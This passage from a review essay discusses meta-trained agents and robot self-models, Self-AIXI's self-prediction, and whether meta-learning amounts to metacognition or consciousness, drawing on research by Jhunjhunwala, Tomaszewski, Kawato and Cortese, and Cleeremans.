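| Transformer trained on the test robot | training on that body alone | 0.99 |

This does not show that inferring a body is better than receiving a description of it, because the controller with the description could remember only 64 time steps, and a description of geometry does not include motor strength. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) obtained good results with descriptions. It gave a single policy the layout of each robot's joints and links, taken from its design file, and the policy controlled robots with two, three and four legs, including some new ones, without retraining. Such a policy has little need to estimate what the file already contains. But if a knee jammed, the file would still describe a working one, and the policy would have to detect the damage through its recurrent memory.

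Liu and colleagues ran a test very similar to the limping example on a real four-legged robot. When they locked one of its knees as it walked, it tipped forwards, then moved its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again within two or three seconds. No robot in training had three legs. Another robot switched from rolling to walking when they locked its wheels, and went back to rolling when they released them. A two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt but walked steadily on its third. These are demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often they succeeded.

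Liu and colleagues also examined the network's activations as it controlled four kinds of humanoid robot in simulation. In the first second, the average activations of its second layer were similar for all four. By five seconds, they had separated into a distinct cluster for each body. The researchers call these clusters internal models of the bodies.

The clusters could plausibly represent the robot's body, but different bodies also move differently and send the network different sensor readings. The clusters could reflect those movements without representing the body itself. Researchers could test this by replacing the activations for one body with those for another and checking whether the robot began to walk as if it had the other body.

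### A group of neurons that changes less

In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for an agent's self in the part of its network that changes least when it learns something new. They reason that the agent itself remains while its tasks change. They do not claim that their robots are conscious.

Their main experiment used a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. A network with two hidden layers of 150 neurons learned to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" (hop up and down), before returning to walking. Each phase continued until performance levelled off, and the next phase started from the resulting weights. The researchers trained ten networks for 50 cycles each. As a control, they trained eight networks on walking alone for the same number of phases, and they ran further controls for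 the other two behaviours.

The comparison between successive networks had four steps:

1. The researchers gave both networks the same set of robot states and recorded how strongly each neuron responded.
2. They grouped neurons with similar responses. They named the largest group in each layer the "self" and pooled all the others as the "task" group.
3. They matched each neuron in one network with the most similar available neuron in the next, because the same function can move to a different neuron during training.
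4. They gave each matched pair a persistence score p between 0 and 1. It combines how similar the two neurons' responses were with how similarly each related to the rest of its network.

The persistence gap, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta = 100\,\left(\bar{p}_{\text{self}} - \bar{p}_{\text{task}}\right)$$

where the bars indicate averages over each group. Across 916 changes of behaviour, the mean gap was 16.9 points. The "self" grew early in training and levelled off at about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. In the walk-only networks, the largest group stayed very small. Its persistence was almost the same as that of the other neurons in the first layer and only modestly higher in the second. The researchers found a similar gap in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned several sets of manipulation tasks.

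The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶ for the gap but cautions against taking it literally, because changes of behaviour within a run are not independent. The ten separate runs are a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

The researchers used two interventions to test whether the "self" group mattered for learning. In the freezing test, they fixed the incoming weights of some neurons while the network learned another behaviour. Networks did better when the frozen neurons came from the "self" than when the same number came from the task group, with a median advantage of 1.6 per cent over the evaluation period in 594 matched pairs. In the lesion test, they randomised the learned weights of up to 40 neurons per layer. Damage to the "self" did more harm, but the median difference in 504 pairs was only 0.6 per cent.

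When the researchers repeatedly resampled these pairs, the effect was in the predicted direction 92.7 per cent of the time for freezing and 91.3 per cent for lesions. In a second analysis, based on ranks within each change of behaviour, both figures were above 99 per cent. The persistent neurons probably matter more, but the effect is small.

### A body model or shared features

This experiment used continual learning, not meta-reinforcement learning. The outer loop of meta-training rewards an agent for adapting well, whereas each phase here rewarded only the current behaviour. The networks also had no memory from one time step to the next, so if a knee jammed during a walk, the "self" could not record the damage until training resumed.

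Calling the largest group the "self" may also inflate its persistence score. The group's members respond alike, so each has many near-duplicates, and the matching procedure may find a good partner for a neuron even if that neuron has changed. This could happen with any large group. The walk-only control does not rule it out, because its largest groups were small. Comparing groups of equal size would help.

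The more basic question is what the persistent neurons represent. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues write that the agent is the only thing common to every task, but in their main experiment gravity, the flat floor and the format of the sensor readings also stayed the same. Training penalised wasteful or jerky movement in all three behaviours, too. A network that learns several related tasks would probably keep features useful for all of them, such as a signal that the robot is tipping over.

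The paper's reply is that generic shared features would persist but would not help the same body perform different behaviours. This is unconvincing, because features that all three behaviours need would help with each of them, and damaging those features would harm performance. The freezing and lesion tests therefore do not distinguish shared features from a body model.

Changing the body while keeping the behaviours the same would be a better test, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest studying robots whose bodies change as a next step. If one leg became much shorter and the persistent group hardly changed as the network learned to use it, the group would probably not be a model of that leg. A large change would be harder to interpret, because a new body produces new sensor readings, which could disturb any shared feature. So researchers would also have to change the floor while keeping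 the body the same. If the group reorganised after changes to the legs but not after equally disruptive changes to the floor, it would be much more likely to be a body model.

### Systems built to model themselves

A self-model is easier to identify when engineers build it as a separate component. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes an early example by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006). Their robot inferred the shape of its body from how its sensor readings changed when it moved, and it used this model to recover after damage. If a command that used to tilt the robot no longer does, a model with a missing leg may explain the readings better than the old one. An engineer can inspect such a model to see whether it includes the damage, but the LocoFormer network has no separate component to inspect.

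Tomaszewski's own system models the inside of a network instead of a body. The system disables or replaces some of the network's components, records how performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results. It then has to predict the effects of changes it has not tried.

A simple ranking of components by importance is not enough, because two components can do the same job. Suppose performance falls by 40 points only if both fail. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both would seem useless if tested separately. The system has to disable them together to discover that each is a backup for the other.

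Tomaszewski first used an artificial network whose structure he had designed but withheld from the predictor's input. As the number of pairs it tested rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untested changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. When he shuffled the records so that each change appeared with the wrong result, the error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for correct records in the same experiment. The predictor had therefore learned which change led to which effect, not just the typical size of an effect.

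Its predictions also helped in choosing how to reorganise the network. Random choices fell short of the best available choice by 0.38, and choices guided by the predictions fell short by 0.26. However, a simpler method that relied directly on remembered test results did about as well. The predictor did not reliably identify the components that were valuable only in combination. On a standard image recognition test, the approach made a network no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget did.

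This system has a model of its own components and uses it to predict how well it would work after damage. But Tomaszewski designed both the procedure that disables components and the predictor that learns from the results. The experiment therefore shows what such a model can do, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

### Predicting one's own actions

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) define Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour. It is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and plans by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI replaces this search with a belief about which policy it is following.

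Let ω(π|h) be the probability it gives to following policy π after history h. Its prediction of its next action, and the update after it takes action a, are

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid ha) = \frac{\omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

It then picks the action with the highest expected return, on the assumption that its later actions will follow ζ.

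The limping robot might work this way and come to a slope. Short steps would take it to the top, for a reward of 10, and long steps would make it fall, for a loss of 10. Walking round the slope would earn 5. The robot assigns equal probability to following a careful policy, which takes short steps on 90 per cent of slopes, and a hasty one, which does so on 10 per cent. It therefore estimates a 50 per cent chance that it will take short steps. Climbing has an expected return of 0, so the robot walks round.

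If it then has to climb another slope and takes short steps there, the probability of the careful policy rises to 0.9. The predicted chance of short steps on the next slope becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and climbing is now worth 6.4. AIXI would have climbed the first slope, because it plans as though every later choice it makes will be the best one.

The robot in this example could also keep underestimating itself. Once on a slope, it would always take short steps, because they have the higher expected return. But if it can always walk round slopes, it never sees itself do this.

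Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under conditions that exclude such traps. One is that Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies it considers possible. Another, roughly, is that the behaviour it predicts for itself must not fall much further short of optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They also compared practical approximations of the two agents, and the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

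Later work found the proof incomplete. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that Catt and colleagues had not constructed a set of policies that contains the agent's own. They construct one with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behaviour of programs that use the same device, including themselves. They add that nobody has shown that the condition about avoided actions holds for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a different fix, in which the agent sometimes acts at random. In the example, this would eventually take the robot up the slope. The paper proves, without relying on the disputed conditions, that with this change the agent comes close to optimal performance in the long run.

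Wyeth and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI may also describe human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. However, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI has a self-model but does not treat itself as part of its environment. It could predict its own actions, such as the robot taking short steps on a slope, but it cannot represent that a falling rock might damage the computer that chooses those steps.

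Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a physical agent needs a causal model of itself as well as of its surroundings to survive for long, because the world can change its sensors, its motors and the way it makes decisions, and some of the damage may be permanent. The paper proposes a framework for studying this but reports no experiments.

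The video of identical robots could test for this kind of representation, but a robot could pass by following a simple rule and picking out whichever machine on the screen moves when it sends a command to its own legs. If it also avoided stairs because the video showed a crack in that machine that it could not otherwise see, it would be using what it had learned about the machine to protect itself.

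## Whether learning to learn amounts to metacognition or consciousness

In machine learning, "meta-learning" means training with an outer and an inner loop. In psychology, similar terms refer to *metacognition*, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking or learning. A student uses metacognition when she tests herself on a chapter, finds that she remembers little and decides to reread it.

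Meta-learning and metacognition can each occur without the other. An agent can learn bandit tasks quickly without tracking how well it is learning, and a student can know exactly how little she retains but never find a better way to study. The shared prefix "meta-" makes the two easy to confuse. *Shaped-Charge Learning Architecture for the Human–Machine Teams* (2023), for example, discusses meta-reasoning, meta-learning and introspection under a single heading.

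### Uncertainty about a lever and about oneself

Suppose an agent has pulled one lever twice, with one payout, and another lever 20 times, with ten payouts. If it started with no preference, it should estimate that each lever pays half the time. But its belief about the first lever is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.22 compared with 0.10 for the second, so it may try the first lever again to learn more. To do this, the agent has to track uncertainty about the levers, but it doesn't have to represent how reliable its own memory or judgement is.

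A common test for metacognition in animals has a similar weakness. *Mirror-induced origination process of human self-consciousness* (2026) describes a version in which experimenters hid bait in one of four opaque tubes and let children, chimpanzees and orangutans look inside before choosing. Those that had not seen where the bait was hidden preferred to look first, which the paper takes as evidence that they could evaluate their own knowledge. But an agent in the Tiger task also gives up some reward to listen before it opens a door, and a belief about where the tiger is would explain that without any such self-evaluation.

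A better test would keep the agent's chance of being wrong the same and vary the reason. Suppose one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The agent pulls one, which reveals the good lever, and gets one more pull after a delay. In some lifetimes, there is a 50 per cent chance that the researchers replace the agent's record of the good lever with a random one during the delay. In others, they leave its memory alone, but there is a 50 per cent chance that they choose the good lever again at random. Before its last pull, the agent can give up 0.1 of its reward to see a replay of the first.

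| Source of error | Chance of a payout without the replay | Chance with the replay | Gain before the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable memory | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Changing levers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The agent should pay for the replay only if its memory is at fault. It could find this out in earlier rounds by comparing its record with the replay. To check that it had not just learned a rule for this game, researchers could train it with memory faults in some games and test it with them in others. They could also look for activations that track how reliable its memory is. Changing those activations should change whether the agent pays for the replay, but not which lever it remembers.

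Researchers measured the rewards and choices of the meta-trained agents described so far and decoded their beliefs, but did not test whether the agents could tell when their own memory or judgement was unreliable. Two results come closest. Some of the predictions in DiscoRL carried information about the agent itself, because they tracked the upcoming entropy of its policy. The maze agent of Jensen and colleagues decided when to run a simulation before moving, which is a form of control over its own thinking.

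In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe metacognitive AI as able to model its own computations and use that model to improve later ones. The maze agent improved its use of computation, but it could have done so by responding to the distance to the goal, without a model of its own thinking. Johnson and colleagues would probably still call this rudimentary metacognition, since they use that term for systems that decide when to stop a search.

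### Simulation as a link to consciousness

Langdon, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-learning, social cognition and consciousness in brains and machines*, end their review with what they call speculations about links between consciousness and the kind of intelligence that model-based reinforcement learning provides. One of them, Ryota Kanai, also helped to write a more detailed argument, *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022). In outline, it runs as follows:

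1. An agent is more intelligent if it can learn new skills with less experience, knowledge and built-in advantage.
2. The functions that three theories assign to consciousness help with this. In *global workspace theory*, the function is to share information among specialised systems. In *information generation theory*, it is to simulate events, including ones the senses are not reporting. In *attention schema theory*, it is to model and control one's own attention.
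3. An agent that combined these functions would therefore be more intelligent, and also closer to what consciousness does in people.

Meta-trained agents seem to fit the first premise well, but their earlier experience lowers their score on this measure of intelligence. AdA, for example, adapted in minutes, but only after more than a century of simulated play.

Information generation theory has the closest connection to model-based reinforcement learning. The maze agent meets part of the theory's requirement because it imagines up to eight moves ahead, but VariBAD does not, because it acts without using its decoder's predictions. Juliani and colleagues distinguish simulating the future in a limited setting from *mental time travel*, which covers many possible environments and ways of behaving. The maze agent does only the first, because it simulates its own policy in the current maze.

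The argument is about *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. It does not extend to *phenomenal consciousness*, or what an experience feels like, and Juliani and colleagues see no grounds for assuming that artificial agents have it. They acknowledge that some supporters of the workspace and attention-schema theories question whether the two kinds of consciousness can be separated. Supporters of *integrated information theory* would reject the focus on function, because their theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system is organised, regardless of what it can do.

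### Pairs of models that check each other

In *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, Kawato and Cortese (2021) try to explain how people learn difficult tasks from few examples. They propose that the brain contains many pairs of models. In vision, one model in a pair infers from an image which objects are present, and the other generates the image those objects should produce. In movement, one model works out the command for a desired movement, and the other predicts what the command will do. If the two models in a pair agree, the pair probably suits the situation.

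Each pair also has a reward prediction error δ. A network in the prefrontal cortex combines the two kinds of error and gives each pair a *responsibility* λ. Leaving out a learned adjustment for the more abstract levels, the calculation is

$$e_i^2 = \text{mismatch}_i^2 + w\,\delta_i^2, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\exp(-e_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-e_j^2/\sigma^2)}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

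where w sets the importance of reward errors and σ sets how strongly differences in error count. The brain relies most on the pairs with high responsibility, both to act and to learn. Metacognition concerns the responsibility of a single pair, while consciousness depends on the entropy S across all of them. When S is low, the person becomes aware of what the leading pair represents.

Suppose three pairs have e²/σ² values of 0, 3 and 3. The first pair has a responsibility of 0.91, and the entropy is 0.37. Equal errors would give the maximum entropy, 1.10. Values of 10, 13 and 13 would also give an entropy of 0.37, even though every pair would fit badly, because the responsibilities depend only on the differences between the values. A system with a single pair would always have zero entropy. Low entropy therefore cannot be enough for consciousness by itself, and much depends on the rest of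 the proposed architecture.

Meta-trained agents have little of that architecture. Many use reward prediction errors in training, and VariBAD's encoder and decoder resemble a pair of models, one for inference and one for generation, but VariBAD does not compare the two while acting. RL² has no such pair, and neither agent chooses among many pairs according to how well the two models in each pair agree.

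An experiment with people is a further reason not to equate metacognition with consciousness. Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, used a brain scanner and a decoder to sort each participant's brain activity into two states. The state determined which of two gambles was more likely to pay. Participants had no outward clue to the state, because the decoder used activity from the gaps between trials, when they had nothing to look at or do. They still learned to pick the better gamble more often within two days.

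When participants judged the hidden state, presented as a direction of motion, their accuracy was at chance. But Kawato and Cortese report that participants' confidence was informative about whether a judgement was correct, and that those with more informative confidence earned more. The evidence that participants were unaware of their strategy, at least until the second of three sessions, comes from questionnaires.

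Kawato and Cortese explain the result by saying that even a fairly low responsibility for one pair may be enough for metacognition, but that consciousness requires high responsibility at every level, from the rawest representations to the most abstract. So an agent that passed the replay test would not necessarily be conscious under their theory.

Cortese and Kawato's model also differs from global workspace theory, which may require information to be broadcast widely between brain areas. Their model requires only that the prefrontal cortex exchange signals with the other areas. In 2021 they had not yet simulated even a simplified version of it. In a later paper, they write that the field still lacks a computational-level understanding of consciousness.

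### A brain that learns to describe itself

In *Learning to Be Conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2020) give learning an even larger role. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature but presumably not aware of it. Under their *self-organising metarepresentational account* (SOMA), awareness requires a system to be sensitive to its own sensitivity, which means having *metarepresentations*, or representations of its own representations.

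They illustrate the idea with three neurons. If neuron A drives neuron B, then B's activity indicates what A is doing, but neither represents the connection between them. That takes a third neuron, C, whose activity stands for the connection and is available to other systems. According to SOMA, the brain develops such descriptions of itself by constantly trying to predict its own activity, the effects of its actions and the behaviour of other people.

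The value estimate in many meta-trained agents looks a little like neuron C, because it is computed from the hidden state and predicts how well the agent will do. But it is trained to predict reward, not to detect whether the hidden state is accurate. In earlier simulations, Cleeremans and colleagues used a second network in a similar position, to observe a first network and assess its knowledge. They leave open how independent an observer must be from what it observes.

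SOMA sets three conditions for consciousness, and meta-trained agents meet them at best in part:

| Condition | Meta-trained agents |
|---|---|
| Enough processing power to simulate some of one's own physical basis and inner workings | Little evidence beyond the policy predictions in DiscoRL |
| Continuous learning that tries to predict future states | Partly met, since many agents update their memory at every step, but RL² keeps its weights fixed and loses its memory after each lifetime |
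| A social environment rich enough to build models of oneself | Absent from bandits and from most of the mazes and robot tasks |

Cleeremans and colleagues add that a conscious agent must care about the states it is in. They contrast such an agent with the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a superhuman level but not for reasons of its own. A meta-trained agent does respond to reward, but its designers choose the reward. This difference from animals may matter less than it seems, because evolution shaped what animals find rewarding.

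The main premise, that a mental state is conscious only if one is aware of being in it, comes from *higher-order theories* of consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block is a prominent critic of this premise. Researchers also disagree about the role of the prefrontal cortex, although SOMA does not depend on it. Cleeremans and colleagues concede that there is little evidence so far that the brain learns about itself in this way.

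### Who controls the learning

In *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that agents need metacognition to keep improving, an argument that does not depend on consciousness. They divide metacognitive learning into three functions: knowing one's abilities, tasks and learning strategies; planning what and how to learn; and evaluating how well the learning has gone. These functions are *extrinsic* if designers fix them in advance and *intrinsic* if the agent controls them.

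Liu and van der Schaar are concerned that a fixed learning loop stops working when the agent meets a new kind of task or outgrows the loop. For example, an agent that trains on its own answers may become better at producing them than at checking them. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, controls more of its own learning. It keeps track of its skills and chooses what to learn next, and it did better than versions with outside guidance, including one with a curriculum designed by experts. However, it always learns new skills in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar call such comparisons preliminary and ask for systematic studies.

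Liu and van der Schaar class the training behind AdA as extrinsic, because experts built the pool of tasks and the method for selecting them. Within a lifetime, AdA chooses what to try, which is a limited form of planning. The bandit network of Wang and colleagues went further by learning faster when payouts changed more quickly. This could count as intrinsic, since Liu and van der Schaar ask who controls the learning while it happens, not who created the controller. But the network was responding to how quickly the payouts changed, and the experiment does not show that it evaluated its own learning.

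Language models trained with LaMer write about their mistakes. But Liu and van der Schaar would distinguish this from metacognitive learning, because each reflection is about how to do better at the current task, not whether the model's way of learning works.

One proposed measure of metacognitive learning is how quickly an agent learns an unfamiliar task. This would be a poor test for meta-trained agents, because the outer loop trains them to learn quickly whether or not they monitor themselves. Another proposed measure, whether an agent can accurately judge how difficult a task will be for it, would be more informative.

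### From self-monitoring to experience

If an agent passed the replay test and could also judge which tasks would be too hard for it, it would have functional self-monitoring. That would not settle whether it has any experience.

Juliani and colleagues describe a person with brain damage who could post a card through a slot at the correct angle but reported no awareness of seeing the slot. Skilled behaviour is therefore weak evidence of experience. But the person failed when the researchers hid the slot before the person acted, which suggests that the person also couldn't maintain a model of the scene. Sceptics can point to the skill without reported awareness, while *functionalists*, who identify mental states by what they do, can point out that a function was lost along with the awareness.

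The philosopher David Chalmers imagined "zombies" that behave exactly like conscious people but have no experience. If such beings are possible, no behavioural test can prove that an agent is conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues answer that any scientific explanation of consciousness must be a mechanism, so a theory can't be faulted for describing "just a mechanism". This is a reasonable defence of looking for mechanisms, but it does not show that self-monitoring is the right one.

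Dehaene and Naccache (2026) defend a "purely computational answer" to whether machines can be conscious, which they first outlined almost ten years earlier. On this view, an agent that carried out the right computations would be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is more sceptical in a draft of *AI and Consciousness* (2026). Experience might depend on biological processes that silicon chips cannot reproduce, in which case humanlike behaviour could be mimicry without experience. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody knows, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute.
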